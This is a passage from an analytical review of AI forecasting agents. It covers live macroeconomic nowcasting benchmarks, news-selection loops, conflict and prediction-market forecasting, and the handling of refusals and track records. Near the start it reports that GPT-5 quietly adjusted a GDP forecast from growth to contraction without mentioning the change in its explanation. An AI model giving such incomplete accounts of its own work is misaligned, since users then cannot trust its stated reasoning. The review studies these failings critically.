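Others are harder to defend. In one explanation, GPT-5 started from first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and applied growth of 1.3% to get $24,379 billion for the second quarter. The multiplication is right, but 1.3% was an annual rate, which gives about $24,144 billion after one quarter. GPT-5's next step was to "shave modestly", which brought the forecast to $24,050 billion, below the first-quarter level. The explanation doesn't mention this change from growth to contraction.

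### When the mechanism and the forecast disagree

A forecast can be wrong even when the mechanism behind it is correct. In the petrol example, petrol might add the expected 0.15 points while air fares and used cars fall in price, leaving the index up only 0.2%. A forecast can also be right for the wrong reason. Petrol might rise just 1% and add 0.03 points, while a jump in rents takes the index to 0.3%. Readers can't tell skill from luck using the headline figure alone, but agencies also publish price indices for petrol, rents and other components. If the agent has recorded how much it expects petrol to contribute, a reader can check that claim separately.

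Both cases occurred in the spring of 2026. In March, US petrol prices rose 21.2% and the CPI rose 0.9%. Petrol has a weight of about 2.9% in the index, so it accounts for roughly 0.6 points of that rise. Zhao and colleagues had several models estimating the CPI every hour at the time. On 4 March, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B responded to the oil shock by raising its estimate for February. It was right that the shock would raise the CPI, but the shock had come too late in February to affect that month's index. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been leaning towards high inflation since before the shock. Its estimates fell in the correct range only about 10% of the time for February and 38% of the time for March, when the rise in petrol prices made its high estimates partly right.

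Zhao and colleagues also try to explain why GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation for March rose from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April. They link the rise to two releases that day, a weekly report showing a larger than expected fall in petrol stocks and Federal Reserve minutes containing warnings about inflation risks. But they found this correlation afterwards, and they have no record of what GPT-5 searched for in a given hour. Stocks fell by 1.59 million barrels against an expected 1.40 million, which was a small surprise after weeks of sharply rising pump prices. The explanation may be right, but it needs to be tested on other releases.

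### Which figure settles the claim

The GDP question had to specify the first estimate because the ONS revises its figures. A claim about monthly prices also has to specify whether the change is over a month or a year, and whether the figure is seasonally adjusted, meaning the agency has removed the pattern that recurs every year. If petrol usually gets more expensive in spring, a 5% rise in April might become 2% after adjustment, and the contribution in the worked example would fall from 0.15 points to 0.06.

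Mismatched definitions can distort a comparison between forecasters. Zhao and colleagues asked their models for the unadjusted monthly change in US producer prices, but the headline figure is adjusted. They found that economists' forecasts of producer prices had persistently large errors. If the economists were forecasting the headline figure, part of that error comes from the difference between the two definitions.

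Rounding matters most when the indicator is close to the claim's threshold. The US unemployment rate is published to one decimal place, so 4.34% becomes 4.3% and 4.36% becomes 4.4%. Even an agent's perfect estimate of the unrounded rate could differ from the published figure by up to 0.05 percentage points.

Revisions also cause a problem in backtests. A backtest set in mid-May 2026 should give the agent the ONS's original growth figure for the last quarter of 2025, 0.2%, not the later revision to zero. With the revised figure, the agent might make a better forecast than anyone could have made in May, or a worse one if people acted on the original figure. Backtests can avoid this problem by using point-in-time data, which are archived copies of each dataset as it stood on a given day.

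A figure labelled with a date may not have been available on that date. In the system that Wang, Feng and colleagues built, a sample prompt about 10 January 2021 includes US GDP "on the prediction date". The US government publishes quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so even the figure for the last quarter of 2020 was not out yet. The prompt therefore appears to contain data that was not available on the prediction date.

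Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, designed a backtest to address this problem. They shifted each economic series to allow for its publication delay and replaced unreleased inflation data with the estimate the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had published at the time. Even so, a model may misremember which data were available on a given date. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models blend first releases with later revisions and often treat unreleased data as already published.

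### A live test on sixteen US indicators

A live test avoids these problems and can give a very different result. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of US inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. However, ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past periods looked as good as established benchmarks.

LiveMacroEval, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is a larger live test that covers sixteen US indicators of output, prices, jobs and housing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-80B searched the web and produced a new nowcast of each indicator every hour. For monthly indicators, they did this from the last week of the month being measured until the official release. The main results cover releases from December 2025 to early May 2026.

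The test compares the models with three kinds of forecast:

- Five nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks. Atlanta, New York and St. Louis estimate GDP, Cleveland estimates the CPI and Chicago estimates unemployment. All but Chicago's rely essentially on public data.
- The Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. It covers all sixteen indicators.
- Auto-ARIMA, a statistical method that extrapolates a series from its own past. It makes one forecast at the start of each period and never updates it.

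#### The score based on share prices

The main measure, the LiveMacro Score, is based on the idea that share prices already reflect the consensus and respond only to surprises. For each indicator, Zhao and colleagues used releases from 2010 to October 2025 to estimate how much a surprise of typical size moves the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They call this sensitivity β. For example, a CPI figure one standard deviation above the consensus has tended to lower share prices by about 0.11%.

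If a model's last nowcast before the release is X, the consensus is C and the standard deviation of past surprises is σ, the nowcast implies a share-price movement of

predicted return = β × (X − C) / σ

When several indicators come out at the same moment, their predicted returns add up. The actual return r is the movement in S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. The score is

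LiveMacro Score = (A − B) / (A + B)

where A is the sum of r² over all releases and B is the sum of (r − predicted return)². The consensus implies no surprise and therefore no movement, so A is its squared error and its score is always zero. A positive score beats the consensus.

| Forecaster | LiveMacro Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 |
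| Auto-ARIMA | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 |

GPT-5's score means that its squared error was about 0.8% lower than the consensus's, which is statistically a tie. The score also depends on using the last nowcast before each release. From 2 to 7 April, GPT-5's hourly nowcasts of March inflation had a median of 2.5%, but its last one before the release on 10 April was 3.3%, the same as the published figure. When Zhao and colleagues used each model's median nowcast from the day before a release, GPT-5's score fell to −0.017 and Qwen3-235B moved ahead with −0.007.

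The next table breaks the scores down by indicator. Each indicator's weight is its share of the stock-price movement explained by surprises. The other columns show each indicator's contribution to the score in thousandths, first for the average of the four models and then for the best of them.

| Indicator | Weight | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 33.0% | −22.8 | GPT-5, +8.8 |
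| ISM manufacturing survey | 28.2% | +1.2 | GPT-5, +9.3 |
| Retail sales | 9.7% | −7.7 | GPT-5, −2.0 |
| GDP | 8.1% | −1.7 | Qwen3-235B, +1.6 |
| Payrolls | 6.4% | −1.3 | Claude, +0.3 |
| New home sales | 4.3% | −0.2 | Qwen3-235B, +6.0 |
| PCE price index | 3.0% | −7.5 | Claude, +0.9 |
| Real consumer spending | 1.7% | −0.2 | GPT-5, +1.1 |
| ISM services survey | 1.6% | −1.1 | Qwen3-80B, +0.4 |
| Producer prices | 1.3% | −0.1 | GPT-5, +2.8 |
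| Housing starts | 1.0% | −2.1 | Claude, −0.3 |
| Building permits | 0.6% | +0.7 | GPT-5, +1.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.6% | −1.7 | GPT-5, 0.0 |
| Durable goods orders | 0.3% | −0.9 | Qwen3-80B, −0.3 |
| Industrial production | 0.1% | +0.4 | GPT-5, +0.8 |
| Existing home sales | 0.1% | +1.1 | Qwen3-80B, +2.0 |

On average, the models improved on the consensus forecast for only four indicators. The CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, account for 87% of the shortfall. The consensus is very hard to beat on inflation. It was within 0.1 points on four of the five CPI releases and exactly right on four of the five PCE releases, so almost any departure from it made a model's forecast worse.

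The models also missed sudden turns. Retail sales rose 1.7% in March, partly because higher petrol prices increased sales at petrol stations. The consensus forecast was 1.4%, while all four models forecast between 0.4% and 0.6%. Three of them had raised their inflation nowcasts for March to between 3.2% and 3.4%, so they had included the price shock in their inflation estimates but largely left it out of their retail sales forecasts.

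#### What the share-price score rewards

The score measures how well a nowcast predicts the stock market's reaction, which is only loosely related to the nowcast's accuracy. Even a perfect nowcast would not score +1, because share prices also respond to other news and to details of the release beyond the headline figure. If surprises in the sixteen indicators explained a tenth of the squared returns, B would be 0.9 times A and a perfect nowcast would score 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. GPT-5's +0.004 looks less negligible on that scale, but a model could also gain points by being wrong in a direction that happened to match the market.

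For the February and March releases, all four models ended up closer than the consensus to the published figures for payrolls, producer prices and the services survey, even though all three indicators lowered the models' average score over the full test. This comparison is only suggestive because the periods differ, and the producer-price result may reflect the mismatch in definitions.

The score also rewards staying close to the consensus. An agent that copied it would have scored zero and finished ahead of three of the four models. Zhao and colleagues work out the condition for doing better. Let κ be the overall size of a model's predicted movements relative to the actual ones, and φ the correlation between the two, measured around zero. The score is positive exactly when

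κ < 2φ

A model with weak but real insight should therefore depart only slightly from the consensus. A separate measure counts only whether the departures are in the right direction, and guessing scores 0.5 on it. GPT-5 scored 0.572 and Qwen3-80B, which came last on the main score, scored 0.567. Claude scored 0.430 and Qwen3-235B 0.388, so their respectable main scores came from cautious predictions.

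Combining the errors on sixteen indicators into a single number requires weights, and this is the best argument for using share prices to set them. Adding up raw squared errors would let home sales and payrolls dominate the total, because they are measured in thousands of homes or jobs. But the chosen weights give 61% of the total to the CPI and the manufacturing survey. They also assume that investors respond to a surprise as they have on average since 2010, even though strong jobs figures can raise share prices when investors fear a recession and lower them when they fear higher interest rates.

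#### The simulated bets

The second measure, the LiveBetting Score, uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket, which offers contracts on ranges of values for some indicators. Every hour, the simulation bets $1 on the range that contains the model's latest nowcast. If the price of that contract is p, the dollar buys 1/p contracts, each of which pays $1 if the range turns out to be correct. Over N bets the return is

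R = (1/N) × (sum of 1/p over the winning bets) − 1

A winning bet at $0.11 returns about nine times the stake, so forecasters score higher when they predict an outcome correctly before the market price reflects it.

For GDP, all four models made money. Three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and New York's beat them all. For unemployment, Claude came first, while the consensus and both Qwen models lost every bet. The order was very different for the CPI:

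| Forecaster | Return on CPI bets |
|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | +91.5% |
| Bloomberg consensus | +44.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | +11.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.0% |
| GPT-5 | −40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −72.0% |

Cleveland's model uses daily oil and weekly petrol prices, which is exactly what the worked example calls for, and that spring it paid off.

The number of bets greatly overstates the evidence behind these returns, because a model that settles on the right range early wins the same bet hundreds of times. Each model made more than a thousand hourly bets on GDP, but they all depended on a single release, the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026. The CPI and unemployment results depend on two releases each.

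#### Did the models copy the economists?

A model that can search the web might simply look up the consensus or a Federal Reserve nowcast. Zhao and colleagues looked for three signs of this:

- A copier's nowcast should end up at the published forecast. The models' last nowcasts were typically 0.42 standard deviations of past surprises away from the consensus, and the gap did not close as the release approached.
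- A copier should revise its nowcast when the published forecast changes. For the CPI and GDP, the typical correlation between the two sets of daily changes was only 0.11, ignoring sign.
- A copier's largest revisions should come soon after a Federal Reserve update. GPT-5's did not.

The tests make it unlikely that the models simply copied the consensus. They can't rule out that a model started from the consensus and adjusted it, because noisy adjustments would produce the same gaps and low correlations. Zhao and colleagues argue that models could not find the Bloomberg consensus on the open web, but in a later experiment the researchers took it from the public website Investing.com. The prompt also includes an instruction to look for "expert consensus". However, GPT-5's explanations cite mostly official sources. Investing.com accounts for 1.5% of citations, and Trading Economics, a similar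 site, accounts for 3.5%.

#### A second run in the summer

All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. A later run, on economic data releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026, tried new scaffolds around the same Claude Sonnet 4.5. One added a financial-analysis plug-in. Another used a team of agents, in which a researcher produced estimates, a verifier recalculated them independently and a coordinator reconciled the two sets.

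This run also has a more direct score, which keeps the formula and weights but replaces the actual share-price return with the return implied by the actual surprises. A perfect nowcaster would therefore score +1.

| System | LiveMacro Score | Score against actual surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with a multi-agent team | +0.020 | +0.019 |
| Claude with the plug-in | −0.055 | −0.297 |
| Claude alone | −0.080 | −0.404 |
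| GPT-5 | −0.118 | −0.267 |
| Auto-ARIMA | −0.611 | −0.853 |

GPT-5, which had tied with the consensus over the winter, was now clearly below it. The multi-agent team was the only system to beat the consensus, though barely, and its lead over the other Claude versions was statistically significant only on the direct score. It beat the consensus mostly by predicting smaller surprises, which averaged 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for Claude alone and 0.62 for the surprises that occurred. Reconciling two estimates tends to produce a less extreme number, much as averaging several runs does. One month of releases is too little to establish the advantage, and because the team used a better scaffold around an old model, the result doesn't show how a newer model would do.

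### Learning which news to read

The models in LiveMacroEval are not given lessons drawn from their errors. The 2024 system of Wang, Feng and colleagues was an early attempt to provide them. It forecast four series: Australian electricity demand, the Australian dollar, traffic in California and the price of Bitcoin. An agent running on GPT-4 Turbo first wrote rules about which kinds of news should matter, such as heatwaves for electricity demand, and used them to select articles. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 2, to continue a series from its past values and the selected news.

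Next, a second agent compared the forecasts with the outcomes on a separate set of dates. It used the errors and all the news from the period to identify articles that the first agent should have included. It then wrote new rules based on these articles, and the cycle repeated.

Selection was essential. The table gives the root mean squared error for electricity demand. This measures typical error and gives extra weight to large misses.

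| Input to the model | Error |
|---|---|
| No news | 336 |
| Unfiltered news | 408 |
| News chosen by the first rules | 314 |
| After one revision of the rules | 287 |
| After two | 303 |
| After three | 280 |

Unfiltered news made the forecasts worse for all four series. Revising the rules generally reduced the error, but not every time. For the Australian dollar, the second revision produced a larger error than the original rules. The main results use the best round for each series, which was the fourth for electricity, the third for traffic and the second for the other two. Someone using the system live would have to choose a round without knowing which was best.

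The loop can also turn a coincidence into a rule. After one forecast of the Australian dollar, the agent noticed a report on the first day of a lockdown in Brisbane and wrote five rules from it, most of them predicting a weaker currency. The next round tests all the rules together, so a bad rule can remain among good ones.

Later systems changed different parts of the loop. In *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026), a separate model scores each candidate article for usefulness, and the rules stay fixed once the system is in use. In *CompEvo* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), several agents compete, each writing its own rules and making its own forecast. Agents with better records get more weight in the combined forecast, and training discourages agents from adopting similar rules. On the same four kinds of series, CompEvo's error was on average about 30% lower than that of the best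 rival multi-agent system.

The comparison in *CompEvo* also casts doubt on the 2024 results. It reports an average absolute error of 251 on electricity demand for a method labelled N2F, apparently the system described in *From News to Forecast*. The original paper reported 181. For the exchange rate, the error in *CompEvo* is nearly three times the original figure.

The agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a statistical forecast and revises it in response to an event. The system records the event, the reason for the revision, both forecasts and the outcome. If the revision made the forecast worse, the agent writes a one-sentence lesson for similar events. This method comes closer to testing a hypothesis than the 2024 loop did, because comparing the two forecasts isolates the effect of the news.

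Other researchers have studied when text improves forecasts. *When Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) tested this on artificial series whose trend changes direction. Text improved the forecasts substantially only when the change was still to come and the text alone revealed its direction, and it added little when the change was already visible in the numbers. The quality of the text matters too. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports that the error of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell by 7.3% when the event descriptions in an existing benchmark were replaced with better ones, matched more carefully to the dates of the series.

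Reliability is still a weak point. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) presents a method that feeds text into a model built for numerical series. The method lowers the average error by up to 12% but has no step for detecting misleading text, which the paper leaves to future work. Event descriptions can also contain information from after the forecast date. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a continually updated benchmark for forecasts that use event texts, partly because earlier benchmarks did not check for such information.

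Learning from forecast errors would be harder with official indicators than with electricity demand. Electricity demand provides 48 outcomes a day, while an agent that revised its rules after each monthly CPI release would have only twelve errors a year to learn from.

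## Forecasting conflicts, elections and diplomacy

A war or a peace agreement may give an agent only one outcome to learn from, and people can disagree about which past cases to use for the base rate. An agent forecasting a truce between the United States and Iran could calculate the rate from every ceasefire since 1945, only those between governments, or only the few involving Iran.

The people who decide political events often hide their plans. On 27 February 2026, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, news outlets reported a huge US military build-up and progress at talks in Geneva. The build-up could have been preparation for war or a way to gain leverage in the talks. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports a spike in bets on war an hour before the strikes. If some traders had inside information, which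 the spike doesn't prove, an agent could not have found it by searching the news.

Much political coverage also consists of predictions. An article headlined "Talks likely to resume" reports someone's expectation, so an agent that treats it as independent evidence is partly copying another forecaster.

### Conflict counts, coded events and one-off events

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) lists battles, riots and other incidents by date and place, so forecasting questions can be about counts, such as whether ACLED will record more than 70 battles in a country next month. Suppose the count passed 70 in four of the last 24 months. Murphy's formula for temperatures gives (4 + 1) / (24 + 2), or about 19%. But fighting comes in spells, so 19% is probably much too low if those four months were the most recent ones, and probably too high if they belong to an offensive that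 ended last year. On ForecastBench's questions about a tenfold rise in conflict, a forecast near zero scores well except when a war breaks out.

Other questions are about how one country will act towards another. GDELT classifies such actions using CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a scheme of 20 broad categories divided into narrower ones. For example, if Australia's leader announced a visit to China, GDELT would record it under code 036, "express intent to meet or negotiate". An agent might have to predict which codes will describe Australia's actions towards China on 18 November 2023. The base rate, which is how often each code has appeared for that pair of countries, is a good predictor when relations change slowly. It fails when they change abruptly, such as when two governments sign an agreement or one releases the other's prisoners.

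A one-off event, such as a ceasefire lasting until a given date, has no historical series, but a forecaster can use past truces to estimate a daily risk of collapse. Market prices also imply a daily risk. *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%* (Francis, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Polymarket gave the US–Iran ceasefire a 97% chance of lasting through 25 September and a 90% chance of lasting through 30 September. Dividing 0.90 by 0.97 gives a 93% chance that a truce still holding after 25 September would last five more days, or a risk of about 1.5% a day. A constant daily risk is a reasonable starting point, but it ignores scheduled events, such as a round of talks or the day a truce expires.

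### MIRAI, an early test on coded events

*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 705 queries about November 2023. Each query named two countries and a date, and the agent had to list the CAMEO codes for what the first country would do to the second that day. Depending on the version, the agent could search earlier GDELT records, earlier news articles, both or neither.

The score, called F1, combines precision, the share of predicted codes that were correct, with recall, the share of correct codes that the agent predicted:

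F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the average F1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a percentage, so 100 would be perfect.

| What the agent could use | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, immediate answer | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| No tools, step-by-step reasoning | 26.7 | 10.5 |
| News articles only | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Event records only | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Both | 44.2 | 29.6 |

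The agent that read only news did worse than the same model reasoning without tools. Ye and colleagues suggest that articles add noise and make the input too long. In their Australian example, the agent read that the country's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tensions, and predicted diplomatic cooperation. The event records for that day showed the usual disapproval and accusations, so a forecast from the base rate would have been more accurate than one from the news. Event records also have an advantage because they use the same codes as the answers, so an agent can just repeat recent codes.

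GPT-4o, the best model tested, reached about 33 for narrow categories on a smaller set of 100 queries. Accuracy fell as the gap between the forecast date and the event grew from one day to 90. The models tested are now old. Every query came from a day with heavily reported events between the two countries, so agents had to predict what kind of event would occur, but not whether one would. They also gave lists of codes without probabilities, so calibration could not be measured.

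### How the resolution rule changes a ceasefire forecast

Israel and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in June 2025, and Polymarket offered a contract on whether it would be broken by 11 July. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) reproduces the full rule for settling the contract. It would resolve to Yes if either country's forces struck the other's territory, embassies or consulates with a bomb, drone or missile. The rule excluded intercepted missiles, artillery fire, ground incursions, cyberattacks and attacks by allied groups such as Hezbollah.

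The wording of a question can change the forecast even when the news is the same. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that one country will fire missiles at another before the deadline and, if it does, a 30% chance that at least one gets through. Ignoring other kinds of attack, the probability of Yes is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, if the question requires a missile to get through, and 40% if a launch is enough.

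Actual news can have a smaller effect. Petrov (2026), in *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall 20 Points to 78%*, reports that when the US struck Iran's Qeshm Island during the later US–Iran ceasefire, the probability Polymarket traders gave to the ceasefire holding through 2 November fell 20 points in a day. With the deadline so close, much of the remaining uncertainty was probably about whether the strikes counted as breaking the ceasefire.

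In Levy's example, one language model summarised news about the 2025 ceasefire for another in October 2025, three months after the contract's deadline. The summary described missile fire within hours of the agreement, including two missiles that Israel had intercepted, and concluded that the contract must have resolved Yes. The second model gave Yes a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%. Levy says the summary misstated what had happened, causing the model to fail an otherwise trivial question.

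A question's wording can leave the answer in doubt even after the event. In June 2026 the US and Iran announced an interim agreement, but Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that Polymarket's Iran peace contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The rule excluded temporary ceasefires, according to Yang in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, and the agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. Traders who wanted a Yes pointed out that Pakistan's prime minister had called the agreement an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

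The contract resolved Yes. Losing bettors objected that the memorandum only committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026). Before that ruling, a forecaster who knew about the memorandum still had to estimate the chance that it would count under the contract. If that chance was 50%, the right forecast was also 50%, while the right forecast for whether the two governments would announce any agreement was nearly 100%.

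### When added news makes forecasts worse

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) compared models' forecasts with and without news. They collected about 10,000 questions for January to July 2025 from Polymarket, Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Removing trivial and purely personal questions left 392, from which they drew a sample of 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered first without search, then with up to ten news extracts from before the date of each question.

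The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

The high figure for geopolitics may be weak evidence of political insight. Questions about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline often resolve No. If 21 of the 25 questions did, a program that always answered No would get 84% right.

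On average, news helped with finance and sports and hurt with entertainment and technology. GPT-5, the newest model, did not lose accuracy in any category and improved in four, while GPT-4.1 lost accuracy in five and Claude in four. This suggests that better models are less easily misled, but with 25 questions per category, a single answer changes a model's accuracy by 4 points. On FABENCH, another benchmark, search also helped little with geopolitics.

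Karkar and Chopra name three ways in which news led models astray:

- **Recency bias** is giving too much weight to the latest reports. One model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June, then changed its answer after reading about "record highs".
- **Rumour overweighting** is treating speculation as fact. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered No with 0.85 confidence. It switched to Yes after reading headlines that said such a rise was likely.
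- **Definition drift** is a change in what the model takes a term to mean. One question asked when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. With news extracts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model answered a question about that event instead.

The tariff example is the most typical of politics. The headlines described what officials might do, but the question would resolve Yes only if the tariff was in force by the deadline.

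The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each answer it chose a probability of at least 50%, its score could not have been worse than 0.34, because a correct answer would score at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. The prompt required an answer and a confidence level, and the scoring formula apparently treated the confidence as the probability of Yes. A No answer with 0.85 confidence would then be scored as an 85% chance of Yes.

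Results on a larger set of questions also suggest that politics can be easier to forecast than economics. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models news summaries and questions from a 2024 Metaculus tournament. Eleven had a better Brier score on politics than on economics. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. Lu suggests that the economic questions were harder partly because many split one figure, such as inflation, into several narrow ranges.

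### Forecasts during the 2026 Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied how models would have forecast the first days of the war. They chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours, and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers. Five models received news published before each moment but could not search for more. The war began after the models' training cutoffs.

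The score is 1 minus the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.50 and a perfect one scores 1. The models averaged 0.72 overall. They scored 0.79 on economic effects and 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, but only 0.67 both on its spread to other countries and on political signals and leadership. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economic consequences than on ambiguous intentions.

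The questions are too loose to establish this. One economic question asked whether attacks on tankers and refineries could cause significant volatility in oil prices, which was close to certain. A political one asked whether the conflict's intensity could begin to decrease, but gave no measure or deadline. Li and colleagues marked an event as Yes if it had happened by the time they wrote the paper in mid-March, and they warn against treating the results as a benchmark. There were only nine economic questions and seven on political signals, many of them about connected events. The distance score also rewards exaggeration, so GPT-5.4 could have come last, with 0.63, partly because its forecasts were cautious.

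The models' explanations are more informative. On 27 February, all five thought US strikes were imminent. When asked separately whether the US might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to the reported progress in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a lower chance, arguing that the build-up had trapped the US, which would lose credibility if it withdrew. Gemini also overestimated the chance that Britain would join the war, after reading calls to join from opposition politicians who had no power to order it.

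Li and colleagues also asked how the conflict would end, but did not score the answers. Before the strikes, every model predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, which is hard to reconcile with their warnings of imminent war. By 6 March, they mostly predicted a fragile pause in the fighting within four to eight weeks. By 22 April, nearly seven weeks later, a ceasefire was in the news.

There is less evidence on elections. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) examines models' predictions of how favourably voters viewed the candidates during the 2024 US presidential race. Such ratings are an input to an election forecast but are not themselves a forecast of who will win.

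### A trading agent for political contracts

The political scientist Hall, in *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, describes building an agent over the 2025 holidays to find good bets on Kalshi. The program downloaded the site's political contracts, and Anthropic's small Haiku model read their resolution rules. The program then searched GDELT for news, and two larger models, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, estimated the probabilities. To limit costs, Haiku screened all 675 active contracts and Opus examined only the 25 most promising. A dashboard ranked the contracts by the gap between the agent's estimate and the market price.

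The first bet on the list was that Republicans would win both houses of Congress in November 2026. The market price was 20% and the agent's estimate was 52.9%. Its explanation was that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won, which would have justified an estimate of 100%. Hall fixed most errors of this kind by putting the current date in the prompt. Ranking bets by disagreement with the market makes such errors especially harmful, because a badly wrong estimate produces a large gap and rises to the top of the list.

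The agent also put Labour's chance of winning the next British general election at 4.1%, when the market put it at about 25%. The agent had relied on recent polls. When Hall asked GPT-5.2, it cited many of the same facts but added that the election was probably far off and that the voting system could still give Labour many seats.

The agent also treated each contract as a separate question, so its probabilities for rival candidates could add up to more than 100%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) documents the same problem when different models each estimate one outcome. On which party would win New York's 2026 governor's race, three models gave probabilities of 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, which add up to 1.33. Dividing each by the total makes them add up to 1, and reduces 0.83 to 0.62, but it doesn't show which estimate was wrong.

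The agent did better when it accounted for the resolution rule. It identified that a contract on Donald Trump's addition to Mount Rushmore required only an executive order, not carving. Hall's first trade was a bet that the administration would not release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein by 28 December. After a debate between several models, Hall bought No at 50 cents and sold above 80, a return of about 60%, but says that one trade proves nothing.

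### Refused questions

In Lu's test, both DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered. Lu attributes this to censorship in DeepSeek's official service.

The effect of refusals on a model's score depends on how the tester counts them. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.180 on 325 questions and refuses nine more. Leaving out the refusals keeps the score at 0.180, while counting each as a forecast of 0.5 raises it to 0.182. If the nine questions concerned unlikely events, such as an invasion within weeks, the model might have scored 0.01 on each by answering, which would have lowered its average to 0.175.

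These differences are small, but they grow when the test covers only one region. A model that averages 0.180 on 21 answers, with the same nine refusals, scores 0.201 overall if each refusal counts as a forecast of 0.5. Good answers to those nine questions would have brought the score to 0.129. Comparing models only on questions that all of them answered avoids rewarding or punishing refusals, but it removes the questions on which a user of the refusing model would get no forecast. The number of refusals therefore has to appear beside the score.

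## Recording forecasts and resolving them against outcomes

Forecasts can be missing from a score because the agent refused to make them, or because the developer left out a question that turned out badly or published results while half the questions were still open. Readers can trust a track record, which is a list of past forecasts and their outcomes, only if nobody chose the entries after seeing how they turned out.

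### What a track record has to contain

A trustworthy record has:

- a complete list of questions that predates the forecasts, each with a deadline, a rule and a named resolution source
- a time stamp on every forecast, preferably from someone other than the forecaster
- the exact version of the model and the scaffold, because an agent with a new prompt or search service is a different forecaster even if it keeps its name
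- the evidence behind each forecast, meaning the search queries, the pages as they stood that day and the agent's reasoning
- every forecast the agent submitted, including those on questions that are still open or that someone later cancelled

The developer has to save the evidence an agent found when the agent makes its forecast, because web pages change and the same search six months later returns different results. With that evidence, a reader can tell an agent that reasoned badly from one that never found the key article.

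A record compiled after the events can't show that the questions were written before them. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a database in which AI collects tens of thousands of public predictions, some of them decades old, and checks them against what happened. Tabarrok was the top-ranked individual but still somewhat distrusts the numbers, because the AI sometimes seems to count remarks about current events as predictions, and such remarks are easier to get right than forecasts.

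Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to the standard. It shows forecasts from three AI forecasting companies with the reasoning they supplied, gives the date of the Metaculus forecasts beside them, and marks which questions were cancelled and which changed after the forecasts.

The record also has to include the scoring method. In *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of ForecastBench, Dominus (2026) found that the benchmark's results file contained Brier scores until 4 March 2026 and Brier Index values after that, under the same column names. Anyone plotting the file across that date would see the scores jump about a thousandfold.

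### What missing forecasts do to a score

Suppose an agent gives each of ten events an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year, and six of them happen. The forecasts for those six each score 0.04, and the other four each score 0.64.

| Forecasts counted | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All, at the end of the year | 10 | 0.28 |
| All except two of the misses | 8 | 0.19 |
| Only those resolved by the end of June | 5 | 0.04 |

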